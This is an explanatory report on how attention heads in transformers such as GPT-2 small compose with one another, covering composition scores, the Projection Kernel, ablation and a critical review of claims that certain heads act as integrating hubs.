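# Hub attention heads and the division of labour among specialist heads in transformers

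## How attention heads pass information to one another, and what would make one a hub

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which components called attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because of its size, has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. Heads in later layers can use the output of heads in earlier layers, so together the heads form a network.

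Some studies report that a few heads act as hubs in this network, taking in the output of many heads and passing their own output to many others, while most heads do something narrower, such as attending to the previous word. Hubs might therefore combine the results of the narrow heads into something more complex. However, the studies do not all define a connection between heads in the same way, so a head that looks like a hub under one measure may not look like one under another.

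### The residual stream and the parts of a head

A language model first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which several heads work in parallel, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. Both parts add their results to the vector they receive rather than overwriting it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself.

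For a model like GPT-2, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that a layer receives at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where the first two terms encode the token and its position, and each $\Delta_c(i)$ is what one earlier component wrote there. Since this is plain addition, a head's input splits exactly into contributions from identifiable earlier components. That makes it sensible to ask how much of one head's input came from another head.

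The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and a single head reads from or writes to only 64 of them at a time. Two heads can therefore use different directions and never affect each other. A head's output also stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so a head in the second layer can pass information directly to one in the tenth.

Each head has four weight matrices. At the current position the query matrix $W_Q$ produces a query vector, and at that position and every earlier one the key matrix $W_K$ produces a key vector. The match between query and key decides how much attention each position gets. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a vector from each position, the head averages these vectors according to its attention, and the output matrix $W_O$ carries the average back into the stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the four matrices only ever act in pairs:

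$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head reads from. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ divided by the square root of the head's width, and a softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head writes at position $i$, which is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$.

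### Three kinds of composition

Attention heads compose when a later head uses an earlier head's output. This can happen in three ways, because the later head reads the residual stream for three purposes.

In query composition (Q-composition), what the earlier head wrote at the current position alters the later head's query. In key composition (K-composition), what the earlier head wrote at the positions the later head might attend to alters their keys. Both change where the later head attends. Value composition (V-composition) changes only the content that the later head copies. Elhage and colleagues treat two heads joined by V-composition as one "virtual attention head", because together they still just move information between positions. For example, if a head that attends to the subject of a clause feeds into one that attends to the previous clause, the pair would fetch the subject of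 the previous clause.

A pair of heads can be connected in more than one way. Wang splits each of the two residual stream vectors in the attention score into the earlier head's contribution and everything else. Multiplying out gives four terms: one without the earlier head, one where it enters through the key, one where it enters through the query, and one where it enters through both. The last term adds no independent channel, because its normalised strength cannot exceed that of either the key-only or the query-only term.

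### The induction circuit

The smallest well-understood example of composition uses two heads in successive layers. Suppose, for simplicity, that each name is one token. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" once and later reaches "Marta" again, a good guess for the next token is "Kowalski".

In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Kowalski" attends one step back and writes a vector that encodes "Marta" into the residual stream. The stream at that position now carries information about both "Kowalski" and the token before it. In the second layer, at the second "Marta", another head forms a query from the current token. Its key matrix reads the directions in which the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Kowalski" encodes "Marta" and matches the query. The head attends to "Kowalski", and its output-value matrix copies that token into the prediction.

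Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. It works through K-composition. The previous-token head has shifted the keys by one place, so a search for "Marta" finds whatever came after "Marta". To check that the heads do this rather than rely on familiar word pairs, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places.

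The original diagram of this two-layer model, which had no feed-forward parts, showed substantial composition with only one first-layer head. A later correction traced this to a software bug. The corrected diagram kept the link from the previous-token head, but it also showed two of the induction heads drawing on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in this model some heads read from more than one source.

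### Measuring composition from the weights

The composition score estimates from the weights alone how strongly one head's output directions match another's input directions. With $W$ for the writer's matrix and $R$ for the reader's, it is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The writer's matrix is always its $W_{OV}$. The reader's is $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}$ for Q-composition, and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. The score runs from 0 to 1.

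Take a stream with just two dimensions, a writer that uses both but favours the first, and a reader that takes in only the first:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norms are $\sqrt{5}$ for $W$, 1 for $R$ and 2 for the product, so $C = 2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. A reader that read only the second dimension would score $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. If the writer wrote nothing to the second dimension, the first reader would score 1 and the second would score 0.

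Real scores are much lower. Wang proves that $C$ reaches 1 only if reader and writer each use a single direction and the two directions coincide. He also proves that $C^2$ averages $1/d$ when orientation is random in a stream of $d$ dimensions, so the chance level of $C$ in GPT-2 small is about 0.036. Two heads that shared all 64 of their directions, weighted equally, would score only 0.125. Two identity matrices, which match perfectly in every direction, score no better than chance. A high score thus reflects concentration on a few shared directions at least as much as broad overlap. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) criticise the measure for this in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, and add that routine preprocessing of the weights can change the scores substantially.

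### Hubs, broadcasters, receivers and specialists

We can draw each head as a point, with an arrow from one head to another if the second reads the first's output strongly enough to count as a connection. A receiving head has unusually many incoming arrows, and a broadcasting head has unusually many outgoing ones. A head that is both is a hub.

A specialist head is defined by its function rather than its connections to other heads. It does one narrow, identifiable job, such as attending to the previous token. A specialist can also broadcast to later heads. For example, the previous-token head in the induction circuit feeds several induction heads at once. It isn't a hub, because it is in the first layer and has no earlier heads to receive from.

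Whether a head can meet these definitions depends partly on its layer. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head can send output to 132 later heads but receive none from earlier ones, and the reverse is true of a last-layer head. A sixth-layer head can receive from 60 heads and send to 72. A hub in a standard transformer must therefore sit between the first and last layers, so a two-layer model cannot contain one. Wang finds that the first two layers of GPT-2 small hold mostly broadcasting heads and the middle and later layers mostly receiving ones, but some of that pattern would appear even if the connections between heads were random. Yamagiwa and colleagues, who identify L4H7 (layer 4, head 7, counting from zero) as a hub, say that their hub scores do not correct for depth. They tried dividing by the number of candidate heads but abandoned this because it inflated the incoming scores of early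 heads.

The cutoff for drawing an arrow also matters. Wang tests each pair separately for each kind of composition, and 47% of the results in GPT-2 small are clearly above the level expected from random orientation. If all of these counted as arrows, nearly every head would have dozens of connections. He therefore draws an arrow only for pairs that stand out among trained pairs of the same kind and the same distance in layers, which leaves 1,051 arrows out of 28,512 candidates.

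None of this shows what a hub does with its input. A head could receive input from thirty others and simply pass on the sum. A hub may or may not be an integrating head, which in this report means a head that an intervention has shown to combine the outputs of several specialists in some task.

### Hub heads and attention sinks

Attention sinks are a better-known kind of concentration that is easy to confuse with a hub. A sink is a token that draws very high attention although it carries little information. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the maximum attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks at other tokens, which feed-forward parts in the middle layers create.

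The points in that picture are token positions, whereas a hub head is a point in a network of heads. Nearly every head could attend to the first token without any of those heads using another's output. The first token also wouldn't meet the two-sided definition of a hub in the network of tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so it has the most outgoing links possible and practically no incoming ones.

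Heavy attention to a sink may mean that a head is doing very little. The induction heads Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token when they find no earlier match. The value vectors at such positions are small, so the head moves almost no information.

### Four things that count as a connection

Studies of hubs have drawn their arrows from four sorts of evidence.

One way to identify a hub is by its learned routing weights. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) built a small language model in which each head has its own channel in part of the stream, and a small matrix, the routing table, sets how strongly each channel feeds each of the others. They identified the hub in their model from this table. The model multiplies by these weights on every input, so they show directly that a path exists. But a channel with a large weight still transmits little if its signal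 is faint. The table also covers only the heads' values and outputs. Queries and keys in this model use ordinary unrestricted matrices, so the table does not show Q- or K-composition. Standard transformers have no such table.

Researchers usually estimate communication between heads in existing models by comparing the heads' weights, using the composition score or a related measure. This needs no text and can cover every pair of heads. Wang describes the result as "potential connectivity, not traffic". Two heads may have well-matched weights but never communicate on real text, because the earlier one is seldom active or the later one attends elsewhere. Weight matches also don't show at which token an exchange happens, a limit that Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge for their own measure.

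A third approach runs the model on text and links heads whose activity is similar. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) borrows the procedure from brain imaging, where researchers correlate the activity of brain regions over time and keep the links above a threshold. Because heads produce vectors rather than single numbers, the study uses a method based on canonical correlations, which compares two sets of vectors by finding the directions in which they vary together. This captures what heads do on real input, but it cannot establish that one head feeds another. Two heads in the same layer of a standard transformer cannot read each other's output, yet their activity may correlate closely because both read the same earlier head. Similarity also has no direction, so a well-connected head in such a graph might be a broadcaster, a receiver, both or neither.

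The remaining kind of connection is a causal effect, which experimenters test by changing what one head contributes and checking whether another head or the model's output changes. Only this kind of test shows that the model depends on a head for the behaviour being studied. The result holds for the inputs and task the experimenter chose, and an effect on a distant head may have passed through several other components. To claim a direct link, the experimenter has to hold the other routes fixed.

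### Ablation

The most common way to test for causal effects is ablation, which removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's performance changes. The crudest version sets a head's output to zero. This can cause extra damage, because part of the output may be nearly the same on every input, and later components may rely on it. Mean ablation avoids some of this damage by replacing the head's output with its average over a body of text, which keeps the constant part and removes only what varies with the input.

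Ablation can also test one kind of connection between heads instead of a whole head. Elhage and colleagues used it to measure how much V-composition mattered in their two-layer model. They ran the model once to record every head's attention pattern, then held those patterns fixed in all later runs. In the second run they saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place, so the prediction depended on the token embeddings alone. In the third they added the saved outputs, which included the effect of heads acting singly, and a fourth run included chains of two heads. The drop in error at each step measured the contribution of chains of that length. Because the attention patterns were fixed, Q- and K-composition kept their effect throughout and only V-composition varied. Chains of two added little in that model.

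Ablation also needs a comparison, since removing thirty heads from any model might hurt it. Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small into communities, sets of heads more strongly connected to one another than to the rest, and froze one community of thirty at its average. To measure copying, he gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model that copies well makes much smaller errors on the repeat. Freezing the community removed 94.7% of that improvement. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads from each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

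The five induction heads in this community accounted for only 60.8% when Wang froze them alone. The other members had almost no effect individually, but they were evidently able to do the same job. This complicates any test of a suspected hub. Kerce and Fox note that a model can compensate for an intervention by shifting the work to other components. If removing a single head causes little loss, the head may be idle, or other heads may be doing its work.

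## A transformer with a readable table of head-to-head weights

Kerce and Fox identified the hub in the Dual-Stream Transformer, a six-layer language model with about 29 million parameters. They trained it on grade-school teaching materials, using a single consumer graphics card. They wanted researchers to be able to inspect the communication between heads directly, and they accepted a small loss of accuracy to make this possible.

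### Two streams

The model splits the residual stream into a token stream $x_T$, which starts as the token embeddings, and a context stream $x_E$, which starts at zero. Each layer then works as follows:

1. Ordinary dense matrices compute queries and keys from the sum of the two streams.
2. The heads take their values from the token stream alone.
3. The attention part adds the heads' outputs to the token stream.
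4. The feed-forward part reads the sum of both streams and adds its result to the context stream.

After the last layer the model adds the streams together and predicts the next token.

Kerce and Fox checked that both streams matter by removing one at a time from a trained model. The loss, a measure of prediction error on held-out text, was 2.85 with both streams. It rose to 3.89 without the token stream and to 3.12 without the context stream.

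They also built a version with a frozen token stream, in which $x_T$ keeps the original embeddings through every layer and attention writes to the context stream instead. This change determines whether the head-to-head tables describe communication between heads.

### Four ways of mixing heads

Kerce and Fox divide the stream into equal channels, one per head. They define four schemes, which differ in how much the channels may mix when the model computes values and when it writes the heads' outputs back to the stream.

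| Scheme | What a channel can receive | Weights per projection (8 heads, 512 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only its own content, unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Only its own content, transformed by its own matrix | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | A weighted sum of all channels | 64 |
| Dense | Any combination of numbers from any channel | 262,144 |

The Kronecker scheme produces the routing table. Its projection matrix is

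$$W = M \otimes I_{d}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad y_i = \sum_{j} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $M$ is a small matrix with one row and one column per head, $d$ is the width of a channel and $I_d$ is the identity matrix of that size. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry $M_{ij}$ with a block $M_{ij} I_d$. In effect, the model multiplies every number in channel $j$ by the same weight $M_{ij}$ and adds the result to channel $i$. Row $i$ of the table therefore lists what channel $i$ receives, and column $j$ lists where the content of channel $j$ goes.

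With six heads the table has 36 entries. A dense projection for six channels of 86 dimensions would have $516^2$, or 266,256.

An independent projection can transform the content within a channel, while a Kronecker projection can only scale whole channels and add them. The schemes therefore don't quite form the hierarchy that Kerce and Fox describe, in which each contains the previous one. Comparing these two schemes changes both whether channels are mixed and whether the content within them can be transformed.

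Replacing dense mixing raised the loss modestly. With dense mixing throughout, the loss was 2.42. Kronecker mixing in the attention part raised it by 2.5%, to 2.48. Independent mixing in the attention part gave 2.50, and extending it to the feed-forward part gave 2.62, 7.9% above the dense model. So more than half of the increase from full independence came from the feed-forward part.

Kronecker attention did slightly better than independent attention despite having far fewer weights, which suggests that exchange between heads helps the model. But the gap in loss is only 0.02, and Kerce and Fox do not report repeated training runs that would show how much the loss varies by chance.

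### From one head to a head in the next layer

Each layer has a value table and an output table. A connection from a head in one layer to a head in the next depends on both the first layer's output table and the second layer's value table. The output table spreads the first head's output over the channels of the stream, and the second head draws on those channels through its layer's value table.

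Suppose head $j$ produces the vector $z_j$ at some position. With $O$ for the output table, channel $i$ of the token stream becomes

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j O_{ij}\, z_j$$

With $V'$ for the next layer's value table, the value vector of head $m$ in that layer is

$$v_m' = \sum_i V'_{mi}\, x_i' = \sum_i V'_{mi}\, x_i + \sum_j (V'O)_{mj}\, z_j$$

The first sum on the right is older content that the skip connection (the addition that preserves the existing stream) carried past the layer. The second is what the previous layer's heads contributed. The weight from head $j$ to head $m$ is therefore an entry of the matrix product $V'O$.

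A head two layers later can receive $z_j$ directly from the stream and also by a longer route, through any head in between that copied it.

This derivation leaves out a step in which the model normalises each channel separately before applying the value table. The true strength of a connection therefore also depends on how large each channel is at that position.

An invented example with three heads, numbered from zero, shows how a hub would appear:

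$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V' = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V'O = \begin{pmatrix} 3&1&1\\1&1&0\\1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row sums of the product are 5, 2 and 2, so head 0 in the later layer receives the most. The column sums are also 5, 2 and 2, so head 0 in the earlier layer is the most widely read. These are two different heads with the same number. A head is a hub only if it has a large row in the product leading into its layer and a large column in the product leading out. If three successive layers all used these tables, head 0 in the middle layer would meet both conditions.

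Looking at the two tables separately can give the wrong answer. If $O$ and $V'$ trade places, the product becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&2&1\\1&1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with row and column sums of 3, 4 and 4. Head 0 now has the weakest connections, even though it has the largest row in one table and the largest column in the other. In this case every head writes to channel 0 and every head in the next layer reads from it. The channel is shared by all, but head 0 itself has no special role.

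A head with the largest row and the largest column in both tables would normally also rank first in their product. Negative weights can prevent this, because two routes with opposite signs cancel. A fair count would multiply the tables first and then add up the absolute values.

### What the learned tables looked like

Kerce and Fox published the tables of a six-head model as heatmaps, with one value table and one output table for each of six layers. In the first two layers the weights were fairly uniform and close to one, which Kerce and Fox interpreted as broad sharing of information. If every entry were exactly one, each head would receive the same sum of all channels, and the heads could differ only in where they attended.

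The middle layers had more structure, with strong weights between particular pairs of heads and weaker ones elsewhere. In the last two layers, the largest weights reached about 3.5. Some weights were negative, which means the model subtracts one channel's content from another's.

Head 0 stood out in the value and output tables. According to Kerce and Fox, it receives strong input from several heads and sends output to many. They suggest that it integrates the work of specialist heads and might let the model combine syntactic features with semantic ones, but they did not test this.

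The paper does measure whether the heads differ. It averages each head's attention pattern over many texts, then calculates how dissimilar these averages are across all pairs of heads. The score runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. In models with Kronecker attention, it rose from 0.42 with four heads to 0.85 with sixteen, while the loss fell slightly from 2.86 to 2.80. So the heads' average patterns overlap less when there are more heads, but this doesn't show that each head has a narrow, identifiable job.

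### The attention-sharpening test

Kerce and Fox also credit the tables with helping to make the model robust. They multiplied all attention scores in trained models by a constant before the softmax. At a factor of 16, each head places most of its attention on a single token instead of spreading it over several.

| Mixing in the attention part | Normal loss | Loss at factor 8 | Loss at factor 16 | Increase at factor 16 |
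|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Dense | 1.80 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 2.28 | 2.38 | 27% |

None of the models collapsed, which Kerce and Fox take as a sign that the models rely more on selecting particular tokens than on blending many. They attribute the advantage of Kronecker mixing to routing. If sharpening makes one head attend to the wrong token, other heads that receive its output can supposedly compensate for the error.

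Nobody has tested that explanation, and parts of it fit the results poorly. Dense mixing lets heads exchange more information than Kronecker mixing, but the dense model's loss increased more. The routing weights are fixed after training, so they cannot change in response to a bad selection. Any correction would have to come from averaging over several heads or from later heads attending elsewhere. A direct test would remove the connections between heads from the trained Kronecker model and check whether sharpening then did more damage.

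The advantage over the dense model is also small. The Kronecker model starts from a higher loss, so the same absolute error counts as a smaller percentage increase. The two models' losses are level at factor 8 and differ by only 0.02 at factor 16. Kerce and Fox report that Kronecker mixing has 2.6% less total loss than dense mixing over the whole range of factors. But integrating the published losses with the trapezoid rule gives about 30.9 for Kronecker and 30.8 for dense, so their table doesn't show this advantage. The gap between both models and the independent one is much clearer.

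### How strong is the evidence that head 0 is a hub?

Kerce and Fox base the claim on how the heatmaps look, and give no numerical hub score or estimate of what would appear by chance. In any table of six heads, one must have the largest total. If the leading heads in a value table and an output table were picked at random, they would match one time in six. The same head would be much less likely to lead in all twelve tables by chance, but Kerce and Fox do not report how consistent the pattern is across layers.

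Head 0 might look prominent in every layer even if no individual head integrates anything. The head 0s in different layers have separate query and key matrices, so they need not do the same job, but they share channel 0 of the stream. If that channel came to carry especially useful content early in training, it could make all of them look prominent. Training the model several times from different random starting points would help test this, because a real tendency to form hubs should recur, though probably not always at head 0.

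Kerce and Fox did not ablate head 0 either. Their architecture would make the ablation fairly easy. An experimenter could set one head's row and column in the tables to average values, then repeat this for each of the other heads.

The tables leave out Q- and K-composition, so a head with small weights in the tables could still affect where many later heads attend, as the previous-token head does in the induction circuit.

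### Frozen streams and the meaning of the value table

A more basic problem is that the plotted model may have had a frozen token stream. In that case the values in every layer come from the original embeddings $x_i^{(0)}$:

$$v_m' = \sum_i V'_{mi}\, x_i^{(0)}$$

The term with $V'O$ has disappeared because earlier heads no longer write to the stream that supplies the values. V-composition is therefore impossible in such a model. Heads can still influence one another through queries, keys and the feed-forward part, but none of those routes passes through the value tables.

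A large column 0 in the value table would then mean that many heads use the first slice of each token's embedding, and a large row 0 would mean that head 0 uses many slices. The output table would still mix the outputs of a layer's heads when writing them to the context stream. But the dense matrices that read the context stream can draw on every channel, so it would matter little which channel held a head's output.

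Kerce and Fox don't say in the caption which version the heatmaps show, but evidence elsewhere in the paper points to the frozen one. They recommend a frozen token stream with Kronecker attention for most uses, and they cite the heatmaps to show what that design makes visible. They also use the tables to explain the sharpening results, which come from frozen models. However, their step-by-step description of the architecture covers the version in which attention updates the token stream. The full specification lists eight heads, while the heatmaps have six, so it doesn't settle which model they plotted.

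A second paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), describes a frozen version in which the value and output projections are both identity matrices. A model built that way would have no learned routing table. The frozen models in the Dual-Stream paper must have been different, since that paper reports separate losses for Kronecker and independent attention in them.

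If the plotted model updated its token stream, later heads could receive the outputs of earlier ones, and the hub claim is meaningful but untested. If the stream was frozen, head 0 may still be prominent in the tables, but the tables cannot show that it takes in the outputs of earlier heads.

### A specialist from a different model

The suggestion that head 0 integrates the work of specialists also needs evidence that the model has specialists. The Dual-Stream paper gives L4H3 as an example, which attends to the correct antecedent of a pronoun in 48.3% of test cases. Kerce and Fox add that such coreference heads receive strong routing weights from syntactic heads in earlier layers.

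But L4H3 belongs to a model with independent attention, which has no cross-head table. The routing weights come from a separately trained Kronecker model, in which the head with the same number need not do the same job. The link between specialists and the hub therefore combines observations from two different networks. Kerce and Fox leave identifying which heads carry out which operations to future work.

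The companion paper gives more detail on what appears to be the same result, since the head and percentage match. Kerce and Fox trained four models of 13 to 22 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They tested coreference on 29 instances, using prompts such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it." In the model with a frozen stream and independent attention, L4H3 gave the correct antecedent the most attention in 48.3% of instances, and the five strongest coreference heads were all in layers 3 and 4.

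The best head in the standard transformer reached 46.9%, a difference of less than one instance out of 29. This fits poorly with the Dual-Stream paper, which reports 25 to 30% for the dense model's heads. The models in the companion paper differ more clearly in where their best heads are, since the standard model's were spread over several layers. Constraining the architecture may make specialist heads easier to find without noticeably improving the best ones.

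The companion paper also tested how separable the specialists are. It identified "recency heads", whose attention to a noun changed a lot when the noun moved from first to last place. It then switched them off and measured whether the remaining attention still favoured the usable object (the key) over the container (the box).

Kerce and Fox report the damage as Cohen's $d$, which divides the average change by the spread of the scores. It was −0.158 in the model with independent attention, −0.298 in the standard transformer and −0.672 in a model whose feed-forward part was independent too. They conclude that separate heads handle position and meaning in the model with independent attention.

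The raw scores support this less well. The model with the smallest effect size had only a tiny preference for the usable object to begin with, and that preference fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of about 86%. In the fully independent model it fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a smaller proportional loss of about 66%. The number of heads removed also varied, from three in the standard transformer to seven in the model with independent attention.

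### Other designs that mix heads

Learned matrices that connect heads predate the Dual-Stream Transformer. *Talking-Heads Attention* (Shazeer, Lan and colleagues, 2020) added two of them to each attention layer. One mixes the heads' attention scores before the softmax, and the other mixes the resulting attention weights. With 24 heads, this adds 1,152 parameters to a layer that already has about 2.4 million.

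The change improved prediction at every number of heads tested. Splitting an ordinary attention layer's 24 heads into 48 narrower ones made the model worse, but the same split improved the model with talking heads. Shazeer and colleagues credit their co-author Le Hou with visualising and analysing the learned weights, so researchers were already examining matrices of this kind in 2020.

A hub in those matrices would differ from a hub in a network of successive heads, because the matrices combine attention patterns within a single layer. If a head had a large column, many other heads in its layer would use its attention pattern, but none of them would take its output as input.

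Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, give an example of why such borrowing might help. Suppose one head can turn a concrete noun into its category, such as "apple" into "fruit", but is poor at finding the right noun. It could take its attention weights from two other heads that are better at finding it. The new attention pattern of head $h$ is

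$$A'_h = \sum_j C_{hj} A_j$$

where $C$ is a head-by-head matrix that they call a composition map. Their diagrams include one head sharing its pattern with several others and several heads sharing theirs with one, which look like a broadcaster and a receiver. But these are simplified illustrations of what a map could do, not maps taken from a trained model.

In Xiao and colleagues' actual design, the map also changes with the input. The model computes a new map for each pair of query and key positions, so a head could be central for one pair of tokens and peripheral for the next. They found they could replace the fixed part of the map with a plain skip connection with little loss of accuracy. Researchers would still have to average the remaining input-dependent maps over many texts before looking for a hub. *Mahalanobis-Based Multi-Head Attention for Complex State Propagation* (2026) poses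 a similar difficulty. Its learned head-by-head matrix is fixed, but the model uses it to compute input-dependent weights that set how much each head contributes to the final attention scores.

The method most similar to the Kronecker output table is in *Virtual Head Attention* (2026), which mixes the heads' outputs instead of their attention patterns. It multiplies the outputs by $I + BA^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow learned matrices, before the usual output projection $W_O$. This step improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 1.19%, even though it is mathematically redundant because $W_O$ could absorb it. The paper suggests that the separate matrices make training easier.

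That redundancy would make a hub in $I + BA^\top$ hard to interpret. The dense $W_O$ that follows can amplify, cancel or redistribute the effect of the small matrix, so two models could have very different head-mixing matrices and still write exactly the same vectors to the residual stream. The Kronecker model avoids this problem at the output step because its table is the whole projection, with no dense matrix between it and the residual stream.

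## Finding hubs by comparing what heads write with what others read

A search for hubs in a standard transformer has to start from each head's weight matrices, because there is no routing table like the one Kerce and Fox built. Yamagiwa and colleagues use a measure called the Projection Kernel to compare the directions each head writes to with the directions each later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, this led them to L4H7, a head that gives an unusually large share of its attention to its own position.

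### Measuring the overlap between two subspaces

Each head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from a 64-dimensional subspace. The Projection Kernel measures how much one head's output subspace overlaps with the query, key or value subspace of a later head.

Two lines through the same point meet at one angle, but larger subspaces need several, called principal angles. To find the first, take one direction from each subspace so that the two are as close to parallel as possible. The angle between them is $\theta_1$. Then look only at directions perpendicular to the ones already chosen, find the closest pair again, and continue until there are 64 angles. The score is the sum of their squared cosines:

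$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

A direction that both subspaces contain adds 1 to the score, and a direction in one subspace that is perpendicular to the whole of the other adds 0. A floor and a wall, for example, score 1 because they share the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular. If both subspaces use axes from the same perpendicular set, the score is the number of axes they have in common. Real subspaces rarely align this exactly, so a score of 10 could mean ten fully shared dimensions or twenty pairs of directions at 45 degrees.

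Computing $\mathrm{PK}$ does not require finding each angle. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, then $\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$.

### Ignoring the strength of each direction

The composition score also depends on overlapping directions, but it gives more weight to those a head uses strongly. Let $u_j$ be the directions a head writes to and $s_j$ their strengths, and let $v_i$ and $r_i$ be the same for the reader. The two measures are then

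$$C^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_i^2\, s_j^2\, (v_i^\top u_j)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2 \,\sum_j s_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i,j} (v_i^\top u_j)^2$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the composition score was 0.89 for a reader of the writer's stronger direction and 0.45 for a reader of the weaker one. The Projection Kernel gives both readers a score of 1, because each reads a direction that the writer uses.

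Yamagiwa and colleagues prefer this because a few strong directions can otherwise dominate the result. Each pair of heads in GPT-2 small has 4,096 combinations of writing and reading directions. In many of the pairs with the highest composition scores, between ten and a hundred of these combinations accounted for most of the total.

The Projection Kernel is also more stable than the composition score. Interpretability researchers often rewrite a model's weights into a simpler form that leaves its predictions unchanged. Ideally, this shouldn't affect which heads look connected. When Yamagiwa and colleagues did this to GPT-2 small, 57 of the 60 strongest connections under the Projection Kernel stayed in the top 60, compared with 16 under the composition score.

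But how strongly a head writes along each direction also matters. If a head writes almost everything along three of its 64 directions, a head that reads only the other 61 will receive very little, yet the Projection Kernel would still rate their overlap highly. Yamagiwa and colleagues themselves cite evidence that some heads with known roles in GPT-2 small have high composition scores even when only a few directions are counted.

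### How much overlap to expect by chance

Unrelated subspaces still overlap somewhat. Suppose we pick 64 of 768 boxes at random and put a red ball in each, then pick 64 again at random for blue balls. Each box has a probability of $(64/768)^2$ of getting both colours, so the expected number with both is

$$768 \times \left(\frac{64}{768}\right)^2 = \frac{64^2}{768} \approx 5.33$$

The average Projection Kernel between two random subspaces is the same as in the box version, but the spread is much smaller because a random subspace overlaps slightly with every direction instead of fully with a few. The standard deviation is about 0.11, according to the formula that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive.

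Trained heads averaged 7.65 across 41,184 comparisons between matrices of the same type (queries with queries, keys with keys and so on), more than 20 standard deviations above the random level. A score of 6 or 7 is therefore weak evidence of any special relationship. Yamagiwa and colleagues also warn against using the random level for significance tests, because even the type of comparison that came closest to it had a noticeably different spread. Their main diagram instead shows only the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of the query, key and value connections.

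### Checking the measure against heads with known roles

The first check used a small model with two layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. The Projection Kernel for key connections was high for only two pairs of heads, which linked the two leading previous-token heads to the leading induction head. The composition score found only one of these links and gave more weight to unrelated pairs.

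Yamagiwa and colleagues used head labels for GPT-2 small from earlier research on indirect object identification. In this task, a model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Peter had lunch, Peter handed the bill to" with the name that appeared only once. Name-mover heads copy the right name into the prediction, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated one. The labels cover 36 of the model's 144 heads and include several other roles, such as previous-token and induction heads.

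The test ranks all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, then works down the list. At each step it calculates precision (the share of heads found so far that have a label) and recall (the share of labelled heads found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.25, since a quarter of the model's heads have labels. In the same test on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which have about half a billion parameters each, a random ranking would score lower because a smaller share of their heads have labels.

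| Model | Random ranking (approx.) | Composition score, average | Projection Kernel, average | Projection Kernel, value connections | Best measure for value connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.395 | 0.289 | 0.428 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.11 | 0.141 | 0.268 | 0.164 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.190 | 0.251 | 0.137 | 0.156 |

On average the Projection Kernel did best of the five measures in all three models. The composition score did little better than chance in GPT-2 small.

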